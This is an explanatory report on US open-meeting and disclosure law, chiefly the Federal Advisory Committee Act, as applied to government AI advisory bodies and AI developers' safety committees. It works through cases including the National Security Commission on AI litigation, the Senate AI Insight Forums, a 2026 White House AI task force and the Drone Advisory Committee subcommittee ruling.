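# Open-meeting and disclosure rules for government AI advisory bodies and AI developers' safety committees

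## The bodies in question and what transparency rules ask of them

A government advisory body is a council, committee, panel or task force that advises a government but does not govern. Several now work on artificial intelligence (AI), with members from companies, universities, trade unions and campaign groups. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have their own safety committees. These committees, made up of either company staff or board members, review a model's risks and advise or decide on its training and release.

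Many government advisory bodies in the United States work under an open-meeting rule, which requires them to announce meetings in advance, let the public attend and keep minutes. AI developers' safety committees have almost no such duty. Where a disclosure rule applies to them, they must publish documents, decisions or membership, or give them to a regulator, but their meetings stay private. Otherwise, outsiders learn only what the company chooses to tell them.

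### Government advisory bodies

The main American law on the subject is the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA), which governs many of the committees that advise the President and federal agencies. *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024), a briefing for Congress, counted 1,021 committees under the Act in fiscal year 2023. Statutes required 58% of them, and presidential directives 3%. The median committee had 16 members in 2020. Congress passed the Act because committees had multiplied without a common policy on how they should work, and because a Senate report warned that people could sway federal officials out of public view and against the public interest.

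Some AI bodies are created by statute. The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* provision directs the Secretary of Commerce to appoint a committee (NAIAC) to advise the President on matters including competitiveness, the workforce, and legal accountability for AI systems. It also requires the committee's chair to set up a subcommittee on AI in law enforcement. NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) lists members including a Google senior vice president, a co-founder of Anthropic, and people from the AFL-CIO union federation and the research group Data & Society.

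Presidents create other bodies by executive order, such as the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). The order that revived PCAST (Federal Register, 2025) lets it form standing subcommittees and ad hoc groups to supply "preliminary information".

A body can also begin with little more than an announcement. In October 2026 President Trump used a social media post to launch an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It answers to Trump and his chief of staff, according to *Trump Names National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton to Lead Federal AI Task Force* (Associated Press, 2026). Eleven days later the task force adopted a charter and asked PCAST for a report on AI risk, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Advice about AI risk could therefore start in an ad hoc group,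 pass through PCAST and the task force, and only then reach the President. Whether FACA covers each stage depends on who sits on the body and who controls it.

### Developers' safety committees

OpenAI has safety committees at both the staff and board levels. Staff on its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) review a model's risks and advise the company's leaders. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, oversees safety. The difference matters to anyone writing a rule because staff usually see test results first, while directors have formal authority over management.

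Companies may form more board committees under a voluntary accord on AI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists what the White House expects of the signatories. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic attended the meeting with administration officials. Each company is to "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by January 31, 2027 to review its compliance. Each also agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 to monitor model safety. Neither commitment in itself requires a company to publish what the committee or auditor finds.

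### Four duties that go by one name

People who call for "transparency" may mean any of four duties. FACA provides examples of most of them. The details below come from Stuessy and Marchsteiner unless otherwise cited.

A federal advisory committee must publish **advance notice** of a meeting in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, at least 15 calendar days ahead. The notice gives the time, the place, a summary of the agenda and a contact, and states whether the meeting will be open or closed.

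**Public attendance** lets people hear the debate as it happens. Anyone may file a written statement with a federal committee, but the agency's guidelines determine whether they may speak. Public attendance may be online only, as it was for PCAST under President Biden.

**Publication of records** covers minutes, drafts and reports. Minutes under FACA must list who was present, describe each matter discussed and how the committee resolved it, and include copies of the documents it received or approved. The responsible official must ensure that the chair certifies the minutes within 90 days. No rule requires the minutes to be published before the committee's next meeting, so a reader may learn of a decision too late to object to it. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that some committees had not met the minutes requirements.

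**Reporting to a regulator** gives information to an official, who may keep it confidential. In November 2026, the White House task force was working on national standards for developers to report safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. AI companies had often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. With a reporting duty, the government could learn of incidents promptly while the public still learned of them late.

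Officials can hold a public event about a policy without publishing its text. In August 2026 the White House told a handful of technology firms that it would not publish its framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced AI models. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* adds that officials told the same firms they would hold a public event to promote it. A rule that only calls for an "open" process would not settle whether an event without the text is good enough.

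### Small groups inside large ones

Most of the difficulty arises because committees divide their work. The parent committee is the full body, and a subcommittee is any smaller group formed from it or under it, including those called working groups, task groups or panels. The Office of Science Advisory Committee's *Agenda* (2026) shows the usual relation between them. The committee, which advises the Energy Department's science office, scheduled ninety minutes on July 17 for updates from its subcommittee on the Genesis Mission, the department's programme for using AI in science. One of the two presenters was from Google DeepMind. The day ended with half an hour of public comment. People in the hotel ballroom could hear the update, but that did not let them observe the subcommittee's own work.

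A quorum is the number of members who must be present before a body can act, usually a majority. FACA does not require committees to set a quorum, though individual statutes often do; for the Cultural Property Advisory Committee it is six. Quorums matter more in state and local law, where a gathering often counts as a meeting only if a quorum takes part. Three members of a sixteen-member council are well short of a majority, so their gathering often would not count as a meeting unless the law treats the three as a separate body.

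A closed session is a meeting, or part of one, that the law allows a body to hold in private for a stated reason. Federal advisory committees may use any of the ten reasons in the Government in the Sunshine Act. For example, when the National Institutes of Health closes a meeting that reviews grant applications, it publishes a notice citing trade secrets and personal privacy. The public therefore knows that a closed session took place, and why. A subcommittee that open-meeting rules do not cover may meet without publishing a notice, a reason or minutes.

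Suppose a sixteen-member council meets in public for two hours to adopt a report on AI testing. Three members wrote the text in private calls over the previous two months, and most of the choices came before the meeting began. The council kept every rule that applied to it. The notice went out on time, forty people watched online, the minutes record a vote of fifteen to one, and anyone can download the report. But nobody beyond the three knows which recommendations they dropped, or who asked them to.

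Committees ordinarily vote on finished drafts. FedScoop (2025) reported that NAIAC voted that January for a draft setting out ten AI priorities for the new administration. The draft by NAIAC (2025), marked "pre-decisional", is dated six days before the vote. This is not improper, since sixteen people cannot write a document together in a meeting. It becomes a problem when the people preparing the draft also make the committee's decisions. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, argues that this happened at the federal Drone Advisory Committee. EPIC's *Federal Advisory Committee Act* accuses that committee of ignoring privacy risks and concealing much of its work in closed subcommittees. This is one side's account, because EPIC was the plaintiff, but its lawsuit did bring out hundreds of pages of records.

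### What speaks for openness, and what for privacy

The oldest argument for openness is that advice may serve the firms it concerns, a problem known as industry capture. PCAST's membership gives this argument some support. Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, found one university scientist among the first 13 people appointed in March. The rest were nearly all current or former heads of technology companies, including the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia. In Trump's first term, eight of the 15 members were university scientists. The White House said in March that it would appoint more members, up to a limit of 24. The task force has nonetheless asked this council to assess AI risk, including "model control and accountability". Open meetings would let outsiders see what the council's members asked for, though they would not make it more balanced.

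Openness also preserves a record of dissent. People who summarize meetings they ran tend to report agreement, which leaves anyone who disagreed with nothing to point to.

Campaigners press the public trust argument hardest, but it has the weakest evidence. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites Pew Research Center surveys in which the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026. These surveys measure worry about AI but don't show whether open meetings would have reduced it.

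On the other side, people speak more candidly and concede points more easily when their words will not be quoted back at them. Security is a stronger reason for closing some meetings than others. A task force discussing unrepaired weaknesses in the power grid has good reason to meet in private, and so does a safety committee reading test results on biological weapons. Trade secrets matter most for developers, whose committees look at models that competitors have not seen. An advisory body can plan around fifteen days' notice, but a safety committee cannot wait that long when it has to decide tonight whether to stop a training run.

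These are reasons for keeping all or part of a discussion private, but much weaker reasons for hiding who sits on a committee, when it met or what it decided.

### The Senate's AI Insight Forums

Between September and December 2023, the US Senate held nine private discussions on AI, called AI Insight Forums. Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, hosted them with one other Democrat and two Republicans. No open-meeting law applied. FACA covers advice to the President and executive agencies, not advice to senators. Senate rules generally keep committee hearings open, but the forums were not committee hearings. The schedule described them as "a dialogue between experts", according to Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023). At the first forum, only the hosts could ask questions; other senators could listen.

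Schumer defended the format by arguing that hearings revolve around senators' questions and would not work for a subject this complex. He wanted experts "talking to one another" and looking for consensus while senators and staff listened, according to VentureBeat's *Senate begins private AI meetings*. In a letter to colleagues that Fortune (2023) reported, he presented the forums as a way to build on the committees' work and speed it up. The hosts did make some information public, announcing topics and publishing some of their own remarks. After the last forum, Senator Mike Rounds told the press that it was time for the committees to step in.

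Most of what outsiders know about the discussions comes from Miller (2023), who listed the guests and interviewed many of them for *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*. Of the 108 people who attended the first six forums, 44 came from industry, nearly forty from civil society (a category that included unions and think tanks) and 14 from universities. These figures complicate the charge that only technology companies took part. The forum on national security was much more lopsided, with two civil liberties groups and one union among its 21 guests.

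Her interviews give some support to the argument from candour. Mark Surman of the Mozilla Foundation was surprised to find the discussion of openly released AI models less divisive than the public debate. The loss of dissent from the public record is harder to defend. At the eighth forum, Schumer asked each guest to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Miller that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in the matter. That is a serious observation about who was advising the Senate, and nobody can check it without an official transcript. The hosts' published remarks do not fill the gap. Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Closing Remarks At The Senate's Second AI Insight Forum* says that "almost all" of the experts want sustained federal investment in AI, without identifying the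 exceptions or giving their reasons.

Hickok and Rotenberg criticised the forums again in November 2026, when a new Senate majority was about to choose its leader. They had objected to the format in June 2023, before the first forum met. They complain that the Senate never released a comprehensive record, and that the report from the forums focused on funding, contained little on safeguards and mentioned data centres once. They also argue that secrecy helped defeat AI legislation because the press and the public didn't understand the proposals well enough to push for them. The complaint about the record is stronger than the argument about legislation, since bills fail for many reasons and Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations.

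A public alternative exists, at least for a city. On October 5, 2026, the New York City Council held a hearing on AI risks that lasted just over ten hours and had 106 speakers. BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* provides the full text, a table of who spoke and when, and 45 files of the Council's documents. However, people gave testimony at this hearing, a format Schumer had decided against.

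## Deciding whether a government AI body is covered

The Senate forums fell outside FACA because the Act covers advice to the executive branch. For a body that advises the President or a federal agency, coverage depends on the definition in *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023), the chapter of the United States Code that now contains the Act. Applying the definition means asking, in order, whether there is a group, whether the government established or uses it to get advice, whether any member works outside the federal government, and whether an exemption applies. Most of the hard cases depend on who counts as a member.

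### The test in order

The definition covers a committee, board, council, panel, task force "or other similar group", so a body's name doesn't determine whether it is covered. But its members must advise as a group. An official who telephones six AI executives separately for advice hasn't created a committee, but she may well have created one if she brings them together and asks for a joint recommendation. The definition also includes subcommittees, although the regulations exempt many of them from the Act's main duties.

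The group must also have been established by statute, or established or "utilized" by the President or an agency, to obtain advice or recommendations. "Utilized" has a narrow meaning, so a private organisation does not become a federal committee just because an agency reads its reports. Running a programme or making binding decisions does not count as advising.

Coverage also depends on membership. The Act excludes a committee made up wholly of full-time or permanent part-time federal officials and staff. Fifteen such officials can meet in private, but if one professor joins them as a member, the whole committee is covered.

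That creates an incentive to have the professor attend without calling him a member. The federal appeals court in Washington addressed this in *In re Cheney* (2005), a case about the energy policy group that Vice President Cheney led in 2001. The group's official members all worked for the government, but the plaintiffs argued that energy lobbyists had taken part so fully that they were members in fact. The court disagreed, holding that an outsider is a member only if he has a vote or, where the committee works by consensus, a veto over its decisions. It read the Act strictly because a broader reading would intrude on the President's ability to seek confidential advice.

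This rule gives the government a lot of room. An executive can attend every meeting, supply draft text and change officials' minds without bringing the committee under FACA. To judge whether a body is covered, an outsider needs to know how it makes decisions, which an attendance list doesn't show.

### Exemptions

A body that meets the definition may still be exempt. The Act does not apply to committees that the Central Intelligence Agency or the Federal Reserve establishes or uses. In 2010, Congress added a more limited exemption for committees that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence establishes or uses. It applies only if the Director determines that the committee cannot comply for reasons of national security. The exemption does not require the Director to put this determination in writing or publish it. By contrast, an official who closes a single meeting of a covered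 committee must give written reasons.

Congress can also exempt a body, fully or partly, in the law that creates it. Its 2018 defence authorisation act fully exempted the Cyberspace Solarium Commission from FACA. The same act exempted the Emerging Technology and Research Advisory Committee from the duties to open its meetings and make its records available, but not from the duties to announce meetings and keep minutes. This partial exemption is a useful model for a committee with sensitive work, because the public can at least learn that it met.

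Congress sometimes lets an official decide whether a body is covered. Section 871 of the Homeland Security Act allows the Secretary of Homeland Security to exempt the department's advisory committees from FACA if the Secretary publishes a notice of each committee's purpose and membership. The department exempted its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board this way in 2024. The public could therefore learn who the board's members were, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, but had no right to hear their advice.

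FACA does not reach committees that advise state or local officials, which come under separate open-meeting laws.

### What a covered body must do

Coverage imposes duties beyond holding open meetings. Some of the duties below begin before a committee first meets, and one falls on the President after the committee reports. The right to see records is subject to the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request records the government already holds.

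| Duty | What FACA requires | Where an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | The committee may not meet or act until it files a charter stating its purpose, whom it reports to, its expected cost and how often it will meet | The Library of Congress, which receives a copy |
| Balance | Membership must be fairly balanced in the points of view represented | The membership list |
| Notice | "Timely" notice of each meeting, which the regulations set at 15 calendar days or more | The Federal Register |
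| Open meetings | The public may attend and file statements | The meeting itself |
| Supervision | A designated federal official must call or approve each meeting, and an official must chair or attend it | The minutes |
| Records | Anyone may inspect minutes, agendas, working papers and drafts | An office of the committee or its agency |
| Closed sessions | The President or agency head must give written reasons, and the committee must then summarise its activities at least once a year | The written reasons and the annual summary |
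| Response | Within a year of a public report to the President, the President must send Congress proposals for action or reasons for inaction | The report to Congress |

The easiest first step is to check whether the body has a charter. If it seems to meet the definition but has begun work without one, either its officials think FACA does not apply or they have violated it. A committee expires after two years unless a statute sets another term or the government renews it, which requires a new charter.

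The President can waive public notice of a meeting for reasons of national security, but closing the meeting to the public requires a separate decision.

### The National Security Commission on AI

The most detailed court ruling on these questions for an AI body concerns the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Congress created it in August 2018 to recommend how the United States should develop AI for national security and defence. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the 15-member commission, which also included Safra Catz of Oracle, Andy Jassy of Amazon Web Services and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. All the members had other jobs, and four working groups that met monthly did much of the work.

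The Commission worked almost entirely in private for its first year. According to EPIC, it held five full meetings between March 2019 and January 2020 without announcing any of them in the Federal Register or opening them to the public. It also received more than 100 briefings over the same period.

EPIC asked the Defense Department for the Commission's records in February 2019, asked the Commission itself that September, and sued on September 27. Judge Trevor McFadden refused to order immediate disclosure, but ruled on December 3 that the Commission was an "agency" under FOIA because Congress had described it as an establishment in the executive branch. The Commission began releasing records the following month. The first batch included emails, with the correspondents' names blacked out, about an interim-report footnote that attacked European data protection law.

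The government then argued that because the Commission had been held to be an agency, it could not also be an advisory committee subject to FACA. Judge McFadden of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected this argument on June 1, 2020, in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*.

He began with the definition. Congress had set up a "commission" by statute to give the President recommendations, which was enough for the first two steps. He also gave weight to the lack of an exemption for the AI Commission, which looked deliberate because the same defence act had exempted the Cyberspace Solarium Commission by name.

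Earlier rulings supported the government's claim that a body cannot be both an agency and an advisory committee. McFadden answered that those cases used a narrower meaning of "agency", limited to bodies with substantial independent authority, such as the power to make binding decisions. The AI Commission could only investigate and recommend, and nothing suggested that it could compel testimony, so it could be an agency under FOIA and still be an advisory committee under FACA. He also saw no conflict between the two laws' requirements. FOIA would require the Commission to produce existing records on request, while FACA would require it to announce and document its work as it went along.

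The government's other argument matters more for the AI bodies that came later. Congress had declared the commissioners to be federal employees, so the government claimed that the Commission consisted wholly of "permanent part-time" staff. McFadden disagreed for two independent reasons. The commissioners were temporary, because they had been appointed for the life of a temporary organisation, and they worked intermittently rather than on a regular part-time schedule. He drew on a 1993 appeals court opinion about President Clinton's health care task force, in which the judges observed that FACA "would be rather easy to avoid" if an agency could hire ten private citizens for two days and call them a committee of employees. Under this reasoning, a technology executive with a short federal appointment is not the kind of official the exclusion covers.

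After winning on coverage, EPIC still needed a legal basis for enforcing FACA. It did not claim that FACA itself gave it a right to sue, and another judge of the same court had already found that it does not. People usually challenge agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, but the Commission had too little authority to count as an agency under that law. McFadden therefore used mandamus, a court order that makes an official perform a clear legal duty when no other adequate remedy exists. He ruled that the Commission had to announce its meetings, open them to the public and make its records available.

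The Commission held its first public meeting on July 20, 2020, seven weeks after the ruling and more than a year after it had started work. It approved its final report on March 1, 2021, after a series of public meetings, and disbanded that October. EPIC had urged the Commission to propose binding limits on AI use, and it complains that the final report contains none. Still, the litigation produced records month after month, including emails from Schmidt, Catz, Jassy and Horvitz that the public would probably not otherwise have seen.

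### The Super Intelligence Force

The White House task force of October 2026 is a harder case, because most of its members come from within the government. President Trump's announcement, reprinted in RedState's *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026), put four officials in charge: Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; the head of the federal personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The other members include Vice President Vance and Defense Secretary Hegseth, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which drew on a Wall Street Journal report.

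The task force is plainly a group, and the President established it, but it is less clear whether he did so to obtain advice. The announcement gave it the job of coordinating the federal government's efforts, which sounds like administration. Michael also has an operational task, which is to build a system through which AI companies report breaches and other problems to the government, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). But the charter asks for a report on AI's risks and opportunities, and for recommendations on strengthening the government's response to incidents. A body can do both kinds of work, and the government could not easily argue that this one gives no advice.

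So the answer probably depends on whether David Sacks or Condoleezza Rice is a member. Both are to take part as "external participants", according to Hindustan Times. Rice was Secretary of State under George W. Bush. Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House's previous AI czar and left when his time as a special government employee ran out, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* If either is a member, the task force no longer consists wholly of officials. A new temporary appointment would probably not change that if other judges followed McFadden.

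Under *In re Cheney*, however, "participant" may be accurate. If Sacks and Rice can speak but cannot vote or block a decision that the officials want to take by consensus, they are not members, and the task force could take their advice in private without coming under FACA. It is unclear from published accounts of the charter whether either has a vote or how the task force reaches its decisions. From what is known, the task force seems more likely than not to fall outside the Act, but a single line in the charter or the minutes could change that conclusion.

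Each working group has to be assessed separately. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run one on the voluntary accord that AI companies signed in September. A working group made up only of officials is outside FACA. That would change if company staff joined as full members and the group then drafted recommendations.

Meetings with the companies are harder to classify. When members of the task force met the accord's signatories on December 3, 2026, the companies committed to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, CNA reported. Officials who negotiate commitments from companies are not necessarily asking them for collective advice. But the signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. If the White House began convening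 those meetings to get joint recommendations on federal policy, the case for coverage would be much stronger.

If a court found that the task force did have outside members, the government might invoke the exemption for bodies tied to the Director of National Intelligence. It would first have to show that Clayton's office had established or "utilized" the task force, even though the President created it and it reports to the White House. Clayton, who chairs the task force, would then have to determine that national security prevented compliance, and he would not have to announce that decision.

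PCAST, the President's science council, is much easier to classify. FACA applies because a President established the council to advise him and its members include technology executives. By commissioning the council's report on AI risk, the task force moved an important part of its work into a body that must hold open meetings. According to Gold, the report is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of AI models.

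The task force's 120 days began when it adopted its charter on October 15 and end on February 12, 2027, unless the White House extends them. If the council is to adopt its report at an open meeting by then, a notice should appear in the Federal Register by January 28, which outsiders can check. It is less clear that the President would have to respond to Congress, because that duty follows a public report to the President, and this report is for his task force.

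### When a group finishes before the court does

EPIC waited eight months for its ruling on FACA, and the Super Intelligence Force is due to exist for half that time. A short-lived group can finish its work before a judge decides whether it should have met in public.

A lawsuit over Project Meridian now raises this problem. Hegseth commissioned the project, a Pentagon study of future warfare, on September 30, 2026, and wants its recommendations by January 28, 2027. Its co-leaders are Elon Musk, the weapons entrepreneur Palmer Luckey and the former House Speaker Newt Gingrich, working under Emil Michael. In *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the watchdog groups CREW, Public Citizen and POGO allege that the project is an ordinary advisory committee operating in breach of FACA. They say the Pentagon filed no charter and announced no meetings,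 though the panel had met at least twice, according to MeriTalk's *Watchdogs Sue Pentagon to Halt Project Meridian Until Legal Compliance*. Unlike EPIC, they can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, because the Defense Department is certainly an agency.

MITRE, a non-profit contractor, runs the study, which may complicate the case. The Pentagon could argue that MITRE brought the outsiders together and that the department did not "establish" or "utilize" the group in FACA's sense of those words. The plaintiffs answer that Hegseth created the panel by memorandum and that his officials direct it.

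Judge Amy Berman Jackson has not yet decided whether FACA applies. On November 23 she ordered the Pentagon to preserve the project's records, including emails, text messages, drafts and meeting notes. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reports that she was particularly concerned about documents held by MITRE, because the court had not seen the contractor's rules for keeping them. The Pentagon had said an order was unnecessary because it had already promised to keep the material.

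Preservation is an important remedy because FACA's right to inspect a committee's records lasts only "until the advisory committee ceases to exist". After that, the public has to rely mainly on FOIA requests to the agency, which are of little use if the important messages were on a contractor's system or a member's phone and nobody kept them. The watchdog groups also want the court to stop the Pentagon from relying on any recommendations that the panel produced in breach of FACA. That would discourage secrecy more than preservation would, because the department would lose the benefit of the advice.

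Disbanding a group does not necessarily end a lawsuit. In August 2025, two environmental organisations filed a FACA suit over the Energy Department's Climate Working Group, five researchers who wrote a report disputing mainstream conclusions about climate change. The department dissolved the group the next month, but a federal judge in Massachusetts continued with the case and ruled in January 2026 that the department had violated the Act. By then the report had been public for six months. After a group has finished its work, a court can still declare that it met unlawfully and help the public obtain its records, but people have lost the chance to object during its deliberations.

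### Canada's council

Canada has no federal equivalent of FACA. Its Access to Information Act lets people request records that government institutions control, but not attend meetings, and officials may withhold some advice to ministers. The National Council on AI, created in October 2026, therefore has to meet in public only if the government's terms for it require that. Otherwise, Canadians who want to know what the council discussed would have to request its agendas and minutes.

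## When a federal subcommittee may meet in private

Most subcommittees of a committee covered by FACA don't have to announce their meetings or let the public in. The Act's definition of an advisory committee includes "any subcommittee or other subgroup thereof", but it also requires that the group exist to obtain advice for the President or an agency. Since 2001 the government has taken the view that a subcommittee advising only its parent committee doesn't meet this requirement, because it gives no advice to the government.

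The General Services Administration (GSA), which oversees federal advisory committees, wrote that view into its regulations. A federal appeals court accepted it in 2021, over a dissent, in a case about drones.

### How most subcommittees became exempt

GSA used to take nearly the opposite position. Under its earlier regulations, a subcommittee that did not function independently of its parent had to follow every requirement of the Act except the charter. In *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2001), GSA explained that it dropped this rule because it went further than the statute and created a kind of committee, subject to some of the Act's duties but not others, that Congress had never provided for.

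GSA relied on a 1983 ruling, *National Anti-Hunger Coalition v. Executive Committee*. President Reagan had commissioned a private-sector survey of ways to cut federal costs. An executive committee led the survey, and a non-profit corporation organised 36 task forces to do the groundwork. The coalition wanted the records of three task forces. The trial judge accepted that the task forces were "intimately involved" in gathering information and forming possible recommendations, but held that they were doing staff work because only the executive committee advised the government.

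On appeal, the coalition offered new evidence suggesting that task forces had sent reports directly to federal decision-makers, and that the executive committee was approving their recommendations with little or no deliberation. The appeals court said that either fact, if true, might well have led the trial judge to a different conclusion. But it declined to consider evidence he had not seen, and it upheld his decision. Today's regulations treat both situations as exceptions to the rule that subcommittees may meet in private.

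GSA also warned agencies in 2001 that a parent committee may not "rubber-stamp" a subcommittee's advice. If it does, the only real deliberations take place in the subcommittee, where the public cannot follow them as they happen.

### Applying the test

Whether a subcommittee may meet in private depends first on who receives its advice. Under the current regulations (eCFR, *Federal Advisory Committee Management*, 2025), a group is a subcommittee if it advises a parent committee instead of advising the government directly. Its members need not sit on the parent committee. Ten engineers from AI companies could therefore form a subcommittee of a council none of them belongs to, and meet in private. They would lose the exemption from open meetings if they sent their recommendations directly to an agency official.

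The designated federal officer, the agency employee responsible for a committee, must approve every subcommittee meeting and attend all of it. An official's presence does not count as the subcommittee giving the agency direct advice. The agency can therefore hear a subcommittee develop its advice in private, while the public has to wait for the parent committee's meeting.

A subcommittee that reports only to its parent committee must still follow the same rules on notice, public attendance and minutes as a full committee if the parent will adopt its advice "without further deliberations". The regulations do not define deliberation or set a minimum amount of it. Officials must also decide whether to open a subcommittee's meetings before they know how carefully the parent will review the result. If they close the meetings because they expect a thorough debate, and the parent then adopts the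 report with little discussion, it is too late to open the earlier meetings.

Two or more members of a committee may meet in private solely to gather information, do research or analyse facts for a later public meeting. They may also meet privately about administrative matters, such as travel or ethics rules, but they may not deliberate. For example, four members of an AI council could spend an afternoon learning how a company tests its models for hacking ability, but the exception for preparatory work would no longer apply once they began to argue about whether to recommend compulsory tests.

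If the council made the same four people a subcommittee, however, they could have that argument in private, provided the council deliberated on the result afterwards. A subcommittee therefore gives members much more freedom than the preparatory exception does. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* reports that critics have questioned how email fits the exception for preparatory work. Members could spend a week emailing each other versions of a recommendation and call this preparation, even though they were choosing what to advise.

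GSA rewrote these regulations as part of the Trump administration's deregulation programme, and the new rules took effect on December 16, 2025 (GSA, *Federal Management Regulation*, 2025). The new rules keep the subcommittee exemption but cut the notice period for meetings from 15 calendar days to seven. If PCAST plans to adopt its AI risk report on February 12, 2027, notice of the meeting can appear as late as February 5 instead of January 28.

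GSA has also removed a sentence that expressly left agencies free to apply any part of the Act to a subcommittee. That sentence appeared in the 2024 text, reproduced in the Code of Federal Regulations' *What policies govern the use of subcommittees?* The new text does not forbid agencies from opening subcommittees voluntarily, but officials who want to do so can no longer cite that express permission.

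The rewrite also added a safeguard for committees that an agency has chosen to create. Before such a committee can have a subcommittee that includes people from outside the committee, the agency's head must consult GSA and justify the subcommittee in writing, including its expected costs and why existing sources cannot supply the same advice. The public can ask for that document.

### The Drone Advisory Committee

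The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) created the Drone Advisory Committee in 2016 to advise it on bringing drones into American airspace. Executives sat on the parent committee, which had a subcommittee and three task groups on government regulation, access to airspace and funding. EPIC, the privacy group that later sued over the AI Commission, counted 18 committee members with ties to the drone business and nine from traditional aviation. The committee also had three public officials and two university researchers, but nobody from a privacy or consumer group.

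The FAA's founding documents barred the four subgroups from sending recommendations directly to the agency. Everything had to go through a public meeting of the parent committee. The subgroups presented progress reports and drafts at three such meetings in 2017 and 2018, and the committee then sent its final recommendations to the FAA.

EPIC asked for the records of the committee and all four groups in March 2018, received no reply, and sued the following month. The committee's charter expired that May. Soon afterwards the FAA ended its agreement with RTCA, the outside organisation that managed the committee, and launched a new committee under the same name. According to EPIC, the chairman announced at the new committee's first meeting that it would have no subcommittees. No court had ordered this. The timing suggests that the lawsuit had some influence, though the FAA may have had other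 reasons.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2019) required the FAA to release the parent committee's own records, including anything the lower groups had passed up to it, and the FAA produced 652 pages. The FAA did not have to release papers that had never left the lower groups, such as meeting minutes and drafts of proposals they had abandoned. EPIC appealed to get those.

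#### The majority's reading

The appeals court in Washington ruled against EPIC by two votes to one in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Drone Advisory Committee* on April 30, 2021. Writing for the majority, Judge Katsas (2021) read the definition as describing a relationship between an adviser and the government body it advises. Other parts of the Act supported this reading. For example, a charter must name the agency or official to whom the committee reports, and the public may inspect the committee's records at its own offices or those of the agency to which it reports. He reasoned that a subcommittee has to meet the definition on its own, because otherwise every subcommittee would count and the reference to advising the government would have no effect.

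EPIC also argued that the parent committee had merely approved what the lower groups gave it. Katsas found the opposite in minutes attached to EPIC's complaint. The committee had told one task group to adjust a preliminary recommendation and another to reexamine an issue. It had also debated proposals on which a task group could not agree, and voted to amend a recommendation before adopting it.

The remaining question was whether the lower groups' papers belonged to the parent committee. The Act gives the public access to records "made available to or prepared for or by" an advisory committee. Katsas held that a draft that never went beyond a task group fit none of these descriptions. The National Archives requires agencies to preserve subcommittee records, but he did not think this requirement made them public.

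#### The dissent

Judge Robert Wilkins agreed that a subgroup's records do not automatically belong to its parent, but he disagreed about whether the four groups were advisory committees themselves. He pointed out that Congress wrote that the advice must be "for" an agency, which Katsas had read as "directly to" an agency. By the majority's logic, he argued, expert advice to a congressional committee would not be advice for Congress. Wilkins would have asked who set up the group and why. The FAA had created these groups to get ideas for its own drone policy.

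He found support in a 1996 case about scientists who had studied the forests of the Sierra Nevada for the US Forest Service. Their reports went to Congress, but the court held that FACA applied because the Forest Service had set up the group and intended to use its work. Katsas replied that this group had also delivered its study to the Forest Service without going through a parent committee.

Wilkins thought the 1983 task forces were different too. A private non-profit had organised them, and their job was to collect facts, whereas the FAA had told the drone groups to develop recommendations. The task-force case had also progressed far enough for the judge to look for reliable evidence, but EPIC's case ended before EPIC could demand documents from the other side. Wilkins would have let it do so, partly because a co-chair of the subcommittee had told a meeting that he looked forward to giving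 the FAA "actionable advice".

#### Testing the two readings

Suppose the Commerce Department uses one founding document to set up an AI council and a task group of company staff who will draft testing standards. The council discusses the draft for an hour and makes two changes. On the majority's reading, the task group can meet in private, because the council deliberated and only the council advised the department. On Wilkins's reading, the task group must meet in public, because the department created the group to get advice for itself.

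Suppose instead that the council creates the task group, with the same people and the same job. Wilkins accepted that a committee could take private advice from a group it set up at its own discretion, free of government control. An agency could therefore avoid his rule by leaving the council to create the group. Even then, it would be hard to separate groups created by the council from those created by the agency, because the regulations then in force required the agency to approve any new subcommittee. An agency could avoid the majority's rule just as easily, by having the parent committee ask a few questions and change a few words.

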